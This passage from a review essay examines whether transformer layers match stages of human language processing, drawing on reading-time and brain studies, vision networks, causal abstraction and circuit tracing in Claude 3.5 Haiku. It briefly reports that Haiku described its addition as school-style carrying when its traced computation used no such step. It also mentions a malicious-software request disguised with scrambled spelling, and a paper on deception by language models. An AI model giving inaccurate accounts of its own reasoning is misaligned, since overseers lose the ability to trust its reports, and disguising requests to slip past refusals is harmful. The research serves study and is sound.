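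Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that a layer may match a human measure because both use a similar amount of context, rather than because both occur at the same stage of processing. Early-layer surprisal closely resembles surprisal from a simple model that uses only the previous word, while late-layer surprisal depends on much more context. The Maze task also makes people use more context than ordinary reading does.

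This resembles the explanation based on distance that Peters and colleagues gave in 2018 for the order of linguistic tasks. It also explains why a slow measure of human processing does not have to match a late layer.

### Words that settle late

A model could also settle its prediction earlier for some words than for others. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether people take longer to read words whose surprisal settles late, even when the final surprisal is the same. If s<sub>i</sub> is a word's surprisal after layer i in a network of L layers, its resolution depth is

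D = Σ v<sub>i</sub> |s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i−1</sub>| / Σ |s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>i−1</sub>|

where v<sub>i</sub> = (i − ½)/L is the midpoint of the step, and the sums run over all layers. Suppose the surprisal of one word, starting from the input to a four-layer network, is 10, 6, 4, 4 and 4, and that of another is 10, 10, 10, 8 and 4. Both end at 4, but the first has a resolution depth of about 0.21 and the second about 0.79.

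The study covered ten models and eight English reading datasets with about 82,000 words. Resolution depth improved predictions of reading times for words outside the training data, even after controls for word length, frequency, final surprisal and the best single earlier layer. The gain was about a third of that from entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next word. Both gains were tiny. Resolution depth made the average observed reading time about 0.026% more probable under the regression.

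The best control in the study was to shuffle all the layers except the last and recalculate the depths. Real depth beat shuffled depth in seven of the eight datasets, so the order of the layers carries some information about reading. Untrained networks showed no gain. But the improvement over having no depth measure varied widely, and its estimated average across datasets was not significant (p = 0.37).

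Riccio and Maturo also cite a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi's group, which found that the match between layers and human measures reverses in syntactically difficult parts of sentences. A separate syntactic stage should be easiest to see there, so the reversal is a serious problem for the idea of a fixed match between early layers and early human processing.

### Layers and the timing of brain activity

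Brain recordings come closer to measuring the stages themselves. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute story. The researchers ran the same story through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each layer, they trained a linear model that used a word's hidden state to predict brain activity at many times, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They then found the time at which each layer's prediction was most accurate.

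Deeper layers tended to peak later. For words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between layer number and peak time was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus (which includes part of Broca's area, a classic language region) and above 0.9 in two regions of the temporal lobe. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. A region closer to the auditory cortex showed no clear order. The researchers repeated the analysis with Llama 2 and reached the same general conclusion.

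Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, extended this to 22 models, using magnetic recordings taken outside the skulls of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They tested nine layers per model. When they averaged the peak times over nine recent or well-known models, the correlation with depth was 0.99. For GPT-2 XL alone, it was 0.85. BERT and RoBERTa scored substantially lower than the models that read from left to right.

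So BERT, the source of most of the evidence for the pipeline claim, is a poor example of this match with the brain. One plausible reason is that BERT also uses the words after each word, which a listener has not yet heard.

The correlation also depended heavily on context. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.19 without context and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. We would expect this if deeper layers and later brain activity both reflect more context, but it is hard to explain if the layers simply match fixed stages in recognising a word.

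### Why a shared order is weak evidence

Layer number will correlate with any property that changes steadily across a network. Similarly, a child's height and the price of bread may both rise for ten years and correlate almost perfectly, although neither affects the other. A correlation between layer number and peak time shows that peaks come later for deeper layers, but it does not show what the network or the human brain is doing at any stage.

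The large number of layers makes the correlation look more certain than it is. Goldstein and colleagues report a p-value below 10<sup>−12</sup> in the inferior frontal gyrus, calculated as if the 48 layers were independent. But neighbouring layers usually hold similar vectors, so their peak times will tend to be similar too. In a random walk, where each value equals the last plus an independent step, the squared correlation between value and step number averages about 0.44. Correlations of 0.6 or 0.7, positive or negative, are therefore ordinary for such a series. The researchers also tested the correlation by randomly reordering the layers, but this doesn't solve the problem because reordering destroys the similarity between neighbours.

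Their other control is much better. Early layers might mostly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with the layers between holding a mixture. To test this, they replaced the middle layers with artificial mixtures of the first and last, which also change smoothly but contain no additional processing. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relationship with time (p < 0.01), so mixing two words does not explain the whole result.

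Raugel and colleagues used untrained networks as a control and found no match in timing. This shows that training matters, but the untrained networks also predicted brain activity very poorly. When predictions are that poor, their peak times are mostly noise, so we would not expect a clear order in untrained networks, whatever causes the order in trained ones.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested the traditional levels of linguistics. They described each word by its sounds, its meaningful parts, its syntax and its meaning, and looked for a matching order in the brain, but found none (p > 0.1). This does not rule out such an order, because four levels provide very few points for a correlation and each level could be described in many other ways. But although the brain data match the layers of GPT-2 XL, they do not yet support the claim that those layers correspond to sound, syntax and meaning.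 The researchers also cite recent doubts about "a neat hierarchical pipeline".

### What the brain scores measure

Many other studies measure only how well a layer predicts brain activity, which is called its brain score. Middle layers usually score highest, but which middle layer varies. In GPT-2 XL, layer 22 best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, whereas *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) found that layer 7 best predicted magnetic recordings. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that the best layer is relatively earlier in larger models and differs between brain regions. In BERT's stretching effect, by contrast, tasks kept roughly the same relative position in both model sizes.

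Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, investigated which information produces the match, using BERT and brain scans of 18 people listening to a story. For each of six of the ten properties that Jawahar and colleagues had probed, they predicted BERT's hidden states from the property's labels and subtracted the prediction. Probes then recovered the property much less accurately. For example, accuracy on tree depth, grouped into three classes, fell from 79% to 42% at layer 6.

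Removing any of the six properties lowered the brain score at every layer. Syntactic properties had the greatest effect on how the score changed with depth, and the sequence of a sentence's largest phrases accounted for the rise in the middle layers. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

This supports the pipeline's view of the middle layers, because it connects syntax there with activity in human language areas. But surface and semantic properties also contributed at every depth, which fits the parallel stripes of Niu and colleagues at least as well. Removing a property from the vectors shows only what the brain scores depend on, not that BERT and the brain use that property in the same way or at corresponding stages.

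High brain scores can have simpler causes. Feghhi and Hadidi (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined datasets from earlier studies. Brain activity changes gradually, so if researchers assign moments to training and test sets at random, many test moments will closely resemble a neighbouring training moment. With such a split, a trivial feature that captured only this similarity scored higher than the language models. Sentence length and a sentence's position in the text explained the scores of untrained models. On one dataset, these two features and fixed word vectors also explained most of the score of trained models, and word senses and sentence structure explained a little more.

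These findings weaken the comparison's assumption that a good prediction reflects shared processing, although they do not directly explain why deeper layers peak later. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It found that brain scores were robust across languages, model designs and depths, but that neither surprisal nor the compression of information followed the scores' pattern across layers. The study attributes the scores mainly to information about words and meanings that remains stable from layer to layer.

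### Vision networks and the visual cortex

The comparison has a longer history in vision. Visual information enters the cortex at V1, which responds to simple features such as edges. It then passes through areas including V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes studies that found the early layers of image networks best matched V1 and the later layers the inferotemporal cortex. This appeared to be a clear case of artificial layers mirroring biological stages.

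In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) objected that a layer and a brain area can vary together without doing the same job. They proposed a stricter test. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, activity from that area should work in place of the layer's own activity.

In one study, researchers first learned a linear translation from brain activity to the activity of a layer in an image network. They then translated brain activity recorded while someone looked at a new image, inserted the result into the network at that layer, and checked whether the remaining layers could name the object.

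In two human datasets, every brain area, even V1, worked best when connected to the later layers. In monkey recordings, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex also matched later layers best. But when Sexton and Love applied the older method to the same monkey recordings, it still produced the familiar pattern.

They explain this with feedback, which a feedforward image network lacks. The inferotemporal cortex may identify an object and send that information back to earlier areas, where it mixes with the much larger response to edges and textures. The timing of the monkey recordings supports this. Overall activity in V4 first helped to predict later activity in the inferotemporal cortex, but for information about the object, the inferotemporal cortex first helped to predict V4.

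The test may be unfair to early layers, which contain fine visual detail that a brain scan is likely to miss. Sexton and Love reply that anyone who claims a correspondence needs data good enough to demonstrate it, and that the network tends to remove added noise rather than amplify it. The first reply is a reasonable rule about evidence, but it leaves open whether V1 would match an early layer with better recordings.

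Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, measured how closely the order of layers in 29 vision networks matched the order of visual areas in the brain. Networks that recognised images more accurately tended to have a worse match. The match was better in networks with a single path from layer to layer, where each unit drew on a broad area of the image. A transformer's residual stream provides many paths, so there is no general reason to expect its layers to mirror the cortex.

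A more recent paper, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), recorded the layer at which a 24-layer vision model settled on the right answer in an odd-one-out task. The correlation between this layer and human response times was 0.80, but it fell to 0.16 after a control for the model's confidence.

Judging by its degrees of freedom, the first figure comes from 19 group averages, while the p-value of the second implies well over a thousand individual trials, so the two are not directly comparable. Averaging removes much of the variation between trials, so a weak relationship can produce a high correlation. The smaller figure is still statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation left after the control.

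### Tests that could identify a shared stage

The use of context is the most obvious rival explanation for the language results, and researchers could test it by holding depth fixed. They could give a model 1, 5, 20 or 100 words of context and find when its last layer best predicts brain activity in each case. If the peak comes later with more context, as it does with deeper layers, layer order may reflect the amount of context rather than a series of human-like stages. If the peaks all come at the same time, the case for a connection with depth is stronger.

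A more specific test would change one stage without changing the others. If people have a syntactic stage that corresponds to layers 5 to 8, a sentence with difficult syntax but ordinary words should delay that stage in people and alter those layers more than the rest. An unexpected word in a simple sentence should affect a different stage and different layers. The test needs both results because general difficulty could produce either one alone.

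Sexton and Love suggest that their substitution test could extend to language. Researchers could translate brain activity from 150 milliseconds after a word into an early layer of a language model, and activity from 400 milliseconds into a late one, and see whether the model still predicts the next word well. They would also need to test the reverse pairing. In vision, researchers found through this kind of comparison that early areas, which had appeared to match early layers, matched late layers.

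## Explaining by causal variables and circuits

Sexton and Love tested a supposed match between a layer and a brain area by substituting one for the other. Researchers can test an explanation of a network in much the same way, with a simple algorithm in place of the brain. They pick a variable in the algorithm, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and propose where the network holds it. Then they change that variable in both the algorithm and the network and check whether the outputs still agree.

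The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out in full. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a shorter and more philosophical account. A causal model, in their sense, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A very small model is enough for subject–verb agreement:

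S = number of the subject

verb = "are" if S is plural, "is" if S is singular

A neural network is also a causal model, with thousands of variables and with rules that depend on its weights. To connect the two, we need a translation τ that turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after the change that matches i

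for every change i in an agreed set. In other words, it makes no difference whether we change the network and then translate, or translate first and then change the algorithm.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. This should produce a specific new answer, whereas deleting a layer or erasing a property shows whether performance suffers.

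### Swapping the subject's number

We can run a next-word prediction model on "The keys to the cabinet" (the base run) and "The key to the cabinets" (the source run). A model that handles agreement correctly will predict "are" in the first and "is" in the second. Suppose our hypothesis is that the model carries S in a certain part of the hidden state at the last word, after layer 8. If the hypothesis is right, copying that part from the source run into the base run will change the base run's prediction from "are" to "is".

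The choice of sentences matters because the verb might instead agree with the nearest noun. The table shows which verb each hypothesis predicts before and after the swap.

| Base run | Source run | Verb follows the subject | Verb follows the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | The key to the cabinet | "are", then "is" | "are", then "is" |
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | "are", then "is" | "is", then "are" |

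The first pair can't separate the hypotheses because both nouns change number together. In the second pair, the nouns change in opposite directions, so the hypotheses make opposite predictions. The second pair also covers a less obvious possibility, that the model matches its verb to the subject but the part we copied holds the number of the nearest noun. In that case, the swap should leave "are" unchanged.

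A successful swap could still mislead us if the copied part held the output word "is" rather than the subject's number. This is a serious risk near the top of the network, where copying the whole hidden state also copies the other run's answer. We could check by using "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" as the base sentence. The model should predict "was" if the copied part holds only a number, but "is", which doesn't fit the sentence, if it holds the word itself.

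One pair proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this share measures how closely the algorithm approximates the network. The share should be compared with a baseline. Suppose the subject's number differs in 100 of 200 pairs, and the model's own verbs are all correct. Copying something irrelevant leaves every verb unchanged, which is the right result for the 100 pairs whose subjects have the same number, so a useless hypothesis scores 50%.

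"Syntax is in the middle layers" can't be tested in this way because it doesn't name a variable with different possible values. There is nothing to swap and no particular change to expect in the output. We could damage the middle layers and find that grammar suffers, but almost any account of the network would be consistent with that result. A causal hypothesis can still mention depth, for example by placing S at the last word in layers 8 to 10. The layers are then part of the variable's location, and the explanation comes from the variable and its effect on the verb.

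### Variables spread over several neurons

A variable seldom has its own dedicated neuron. Suppose two neurons have values of 5 and 1 in the base run and 1 and 3 in the source run. Their difference, the first minus the second, encodes the subject's grammatical number (positive for plural), and their sum encodes something else. To swap only the grammatical number, we keep the base run's sum of 6 and use the source run's difference of −2, which gives new values of 2 and 4. Copying either neuron's value alone would have changed both the sum and the difference.

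With hundreds of neurons, researchers look for a rotation of the whole vector that puts the variable into a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates and rotate back. Geiger and colleagues describe a network for which the rotation was necessary. The network's task was to classify two pairs of objects as alike if both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. The obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers found no set of whole neurons that carried these intermediate results, but the algorithm fitted the network after a rotation.

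They trained the rotation until the swaps made the network give the algorithm's answers. The mapping between network and algorithm is therefore a trained model, like a probe, and raises similar problems.

### From variables to circuits

The agreement example has a single variable between input and output, but most behaviours need more than one. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The induction head, a well-known circuit component, continues repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", it attends to the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. The strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation, which few researchers have adopted, requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this account of the induction head is incomplete under that definition because it leaves out how the model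 recognises the repetition.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces such paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail. The first step is to build an imitation of the model that keeps the original's attention but replaces the other part of each layer with "features", units that often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The imitation of Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token.

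For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes are active features and the edges are their effects on one another:

effect of feature s on feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, the edge adds 2 to the input of "say Austin". A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the weaker ones and group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in the real model.

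### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer by first identifying Texas or by relying on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital stayed mostly the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

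They then tested the intermediate step with a swap much like the one for "keys". They took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". The direct connection from Dallas still promoted Austin, so the route through the state outweighed it at the strength they used. A weakness of these tests, however, is that the researchers choose the strength. Some swaps, such as those that replaced Texas with something other than a US state, needed a higher strength.

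This is good evidence that the network carries out two steps in order within a single pass. The order comes from the problem, and the explanation doesn't depend on which layers carry out the steps.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a less familiar method. One group of features uses approximate sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

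When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one of the last digits, the rest of the last-digit route weakened while the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, as expected if the model kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The tests are better evidence for the division into two routes than for the exact arithmetic within each.

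Haiku's explanation of how it had got the answer was the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph contained no such procedure, so a researcher looking for layers that matched the human stages of addition would have been looking for the wrong thing.

This case is also hard to explain by depth because the two routes run in parallel. They differ in the information they carry, so saying "these layers do addition" would miss the split between them.

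### Where layer order still matters

Circuit explanations usually still rely on layer order, because causes have to come before effects. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for finding circuits typically assume that influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and, within a layer, from attention to the MLP. This assumption halves the number of possible connections among 24 locations, from 552 to 276. The computation required by the paper's method grows with this smaller number.

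Lindsey and colleagues also found that most graphs begin with features for particular tokens and end with features that promote particular outputs, with more abstract features in between. When they gave the model the same texts in English, French and Chinese, the translations shared many more features in the middle layers than at either end. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in each language, the features that identified the language were in the first few layers, and those for the idea of an opposite were in the middle. This resembles the pattern in the layer-deletion experiments of Lad and colleagues, with specialised work at both ends and a flexible middle.

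The order is loose, though, because some features in the first layer influence the output without any feature in between. In arithmetic problems, for example, features for the equals sign directly promote simple numbers.

The token position can matter as much as the layer. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line. Changing the planned word affected the ending only when the researchers changed it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word there, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. This supports Niu and colleagues' view that token positions can explain more than depth, and it is better evidence than a probe's attention weights.

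Attribution graphs measure depth poorly. Each feature in the imitation can write to every later layer, so a single feature may stand for something the real model does repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an analogy involving Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen. When they used a separate imitation for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Their usual method reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show how many layers the model used.

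### Maps that fit any algorithm

The most fundamental objection concerns the translation between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every output is reachable from some state at each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The first assumption is familiar from Pimentel and colleagues, who used it to argue that every layer contains the same information. (Pimentel is also an author of the new paper.)

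The result follows because the map that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables can compute the algorithm itself. If every input can be identified from its hidden state, a complicated enough map can calculate the variables from that state, exchange one of them, and construct a new state that makes the network give the required answer. The swap can therefore succeed even if the network does not compute the algorithm.

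Experiments showed that such maps are easy to train. One task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed variable was the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to be able to do the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

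Flexible maps also removed the differences between layers. In a three-layer network trained on the matching-pairs task, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at the first two, which seems to suggest that the network makes the intermediate decisions early. With a flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers. The choice of probe similarly affected the order of ELMo's layers, so using interventions instead of probes is not enough to establish where a network represents something.

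The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model represents a causal variable in a form that linear maps cannot recover. But such cases exist in small recurrent networks, so the restriction could make researchers miss real variables. It is also not completely safe, because even the linear maps in the experiments with names sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task.

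In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, the network implements the algorithm. They deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what a system will do on inputs we have not tried, and an arbitrary map gives us no reason to expect that. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes are alike by comparing two decisions, we expect the same child to manage with pairs of arrows. A child who fails has not learned the general algorithm, however well it fitted the first results.

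One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. In the agreement example, one could find the rotation using sentences about keys and cabinets, then test it on sentences about authors and senators with longer phrases between the subject and verb.

The addition features pass a test of this kind. The features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active in a list of academic references, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Year and volume number rise together, so the model can get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. Lindsey and colleagues replaced those features with the ones for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the model predicted 1998 instead.

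This reply makes generalisation the standard but doesn't specify how much is enough. A map that works for new nouns but fails for questions might capture a variable that the model uses only in statements, or it might be slightly wrong everywhere. Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction on maps will vary with the system and the task. Citing work from 2026, they also expect that researchers will have to deal with arrangements more complex than straight directions. So Sutter and colleagues are still right that nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

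### The cost of finding a circuit

Even with the right kind of map, the search for a circuit may be too large to carry out. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the problem of finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one input or on every possible input. A network of only 100 units has about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets of units to consider.

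They proved that both versions are NP-hard. A method that always solved them in a reasonable time would also solve a large class of other difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though this conjecture (P ≠ NP) is unproven. Good approximations are also infeasible to compute in general. If a stronger and therefore less secure conjecture holds, limiting the search to small circuits does not make the problem manageable.

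The proofs concern simple layered networks, which are also a component of transformers. They describe the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to analyse, and researchers seldom insist on the smallest circuit. I think the more practical consequence is that researchers usually can't tell whether a different circuit would have done as well. Davies and Khakzar call this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits, because different ways of doing the analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour. A circuit that reproduces the output may not be the one the network relies on, so researchers still need to test it with interventions.

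Work in 2026 has tried to reduce the computation the search requires and make its results more reliable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* infers the connections statistically and gives a guideline for when this takes less computation than a leading method based on interventions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. These guarantees need not conflict with the hardness results, because proving that a circuit matches the network over some range of inputs doesn't require proving that no smaller circuit does.

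### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the method for use on other models, also says the graphs only "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

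Some of the loss occurs because the imitation is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' best version for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident. For an individual graph, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. In the graph for one request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were corrections, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

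The imitation can also produce the right output through a different computation from the real model's. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains, which is a problem for a method meant to reveal a model's successive steps.

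A more serious gap is that the graphs take the model's attention as given, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but misses the induction step, in which attention finds "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

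Agreement would probably have the same problem. The difficult part is choosing "keys" over "cabinet", and that choice depends on attention. An attribution graph might connect "keys" to "are" without explaining the choice. Swapping S doesn't explain it either, because the swap happens after the model has found the subject. A fuller causal account would need another variable that represents which noun is the subject, and a swap of that variable that made the model agree with "cabinet".

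## Criteria from philosophy, training history and practical use

An interchange intervention can show that part of a hidden state controls whether a model writes "is" or "are". A philosopher would still ask what makes that state *about* the sentence's grammatical subject. A car's fuel gauge and its weight both vary with the fuel in the tank, but only the gauge is about the fuel.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

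Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's internal state represents a property of its input, relative to some task. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A car's fuel gauge meets all three criteria, including the last, because it can stick at "full" when the tank is empty. The car's weight also carries information about the fuel, but it fails the third criterion because it can't misrepresent the fuel level.

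*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains information with the standard philosophical example of smoke, which carries information about fire, and argues that probes look for the same relation inside a network. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Something other than information in this sense must therefore explain how a state can be in error.

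Many researchers already distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses, without drawing on philosophy. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, the computer scientist David Bau reduced many of the questions about how a network works to "what does it know, and what does it use?"

At layer 8, Jawahar and colleagues' agreement probe did much better than guessing on sentences with one misleading noun, so the state carries some information about the subject's number. The score is not evidence that BERT uses this information. The erasure experiments suggest that BERT uses some syntactic information, but they removed parts of speech and grammatical relations, not the subject's number.

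Misrepresentation is the most revealing of the three criteria. At layer 12, the probe misjudged 37% of the sentences and BERT misjudged roughly 3%, so for at least roughly 34% of them, the state led only the probe to a wrong answer. A mistake by the probe therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has misrepresented the sentence.

To find real misrepresentation, one could check whether the probe and the model make errors on the same sentences. Suppose that in 1,000 sentences the probe misreads the subject's grammatical number in 50 and the model chooses the wrong verb in 40. If the errors were unrelated, they would coincide in about 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 sentences. If they coincide in 30, the state probably does misrepresent the subject, and this helps to explain the wrong verbs. Agarwal and colleagues ran a test of this kind, comparing probes with models' grammatical choices, and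 mostly found no more agreement than chance would produce.

"Middle layers do syntax" can't meet these criteria, because a range of layers can't misrepresent syntax in general. The claim would have to be narrower, such as "after layer 8, the hidden state at the verb represents the subject's number for the task of choosing the verb".

### Which property does a state represent?

Even the smaller claim faces what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a fox at dusk. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person mistook the fox for one. But the state varies even more reliably with "dog, or fox at dusk", and if it represents that, the person made no mistake.

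The same thing can happen with subject-verb agreement. A hidden state might push a model towards a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinet" and sometimes also after "The key to the cabinets". Either the state represents a plural subject and is sometimes wrong, or it represents "plural subject, or a plural noun close to the verb" and is always right. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may score well under both descriptions, since the subject is usually close to its verb.

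*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses teleosemantics, an influential theory that a state represents whatever evolution, or a history of successful use, shaped it to track. Language models did not evolve, but the paper argues that the relevant functions can have other sources. Training is a plausible one, because it adjusts a model's weights to make the correct word more probable, and in most published English the verb agrees with its subject. This is a reason to say that the state's function is to track the subject, and that the push towards a plural verb after "cabinets" is an error.

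*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information criterion nearly identical to Harding's, and others related to use, but objects to tying representation to a task. If we show that a state represents the subject's number for choosing verbs, we have to show separately that it does so for choosing between "itself" and "themselves", so each finding explains less. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but neither explains anything alone. To explain why a model wrote "is" instead of "are", we need to know both that a state wrongly marks the subject as singular and how that state affects the verb.

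The point about explanation is fair, but misrepresentation can still be a useful test without being part of the definition, because it separates the probe's errors from the network's. Tying claims to a task also helps in practice. When researchers erased phrase boundaries from BERT, its word predictions did not get worse, but BERT might still need those boundaries for another task.

### The problem, the algorithm and the machinery

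The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a cash register and with grammatical agreement:

| Level | Question | Cash register | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | adding prices | completing sentences grammatically |
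| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | find the subject, determine its number, choose the matching verb |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | mechanical parts or silicon circuits | a particular set of neurons that encodes the subject's number |

A layer number describes part of the machinery, so it belongs to the implementation level. When He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by language models, they likewise list the role of individual layers among their implementation questions. "Syntax" belongs at a higher level because it describes the structure of sentences, which can be either part of the problem BERT solves or a step in solving it.

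The claim that middle layers do syntax therefore connects two levels, and the connection needs an argument. Similarly, the claim that the third wheel of an adding machine does the carrying is true only if the machine's method includes carrying. A machine that looked up every sum in a table might also have a third wheel, but that wheel would not do any carrying. As far as researchers could trace it, Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 also had no carrying step. Assigning syntax to a range of layers first requires showing that the network's method contains a distinct syntactic step. Causal abstraction is one way to test this.

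Davies and Khakzar divide Marr's middle level into two kinds of research. *Semantic interpretation* is the study of what representations a model learns and uses, and *algorithmic interpretation* is the study of what operations it performs on them. They discuss the pipeline claim under semantic interpretation, as an influential early argument from probing. But the claim is about the order in which BERT processes language, so it concerns operations.

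The difference matters because two different algorithms could produce the same probe results. A network might parse a sentence and then use the parse to work out each word's role (who did what to whom), or it might work out both directly from the words, with the roles taking more layers. In both cases, a probe would find syntax in earlier layers than the roles. Only an intervention could distinguish the two algorithms, since damaging the parse should also damage the roles only if the network uses the parse to find them.

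He et al. say most research on the insides of networks has concentrated on implementation, and they think researchers should pay more attention to the problem a system solves. They cite the small worm *C. elegans*, whose behaviour neuroscientists could not explain from a complete map of its neurons and connections. They also repeat Marr's advice to start with aerodynamics, rather than the material of feathers, to understand how birds fly.

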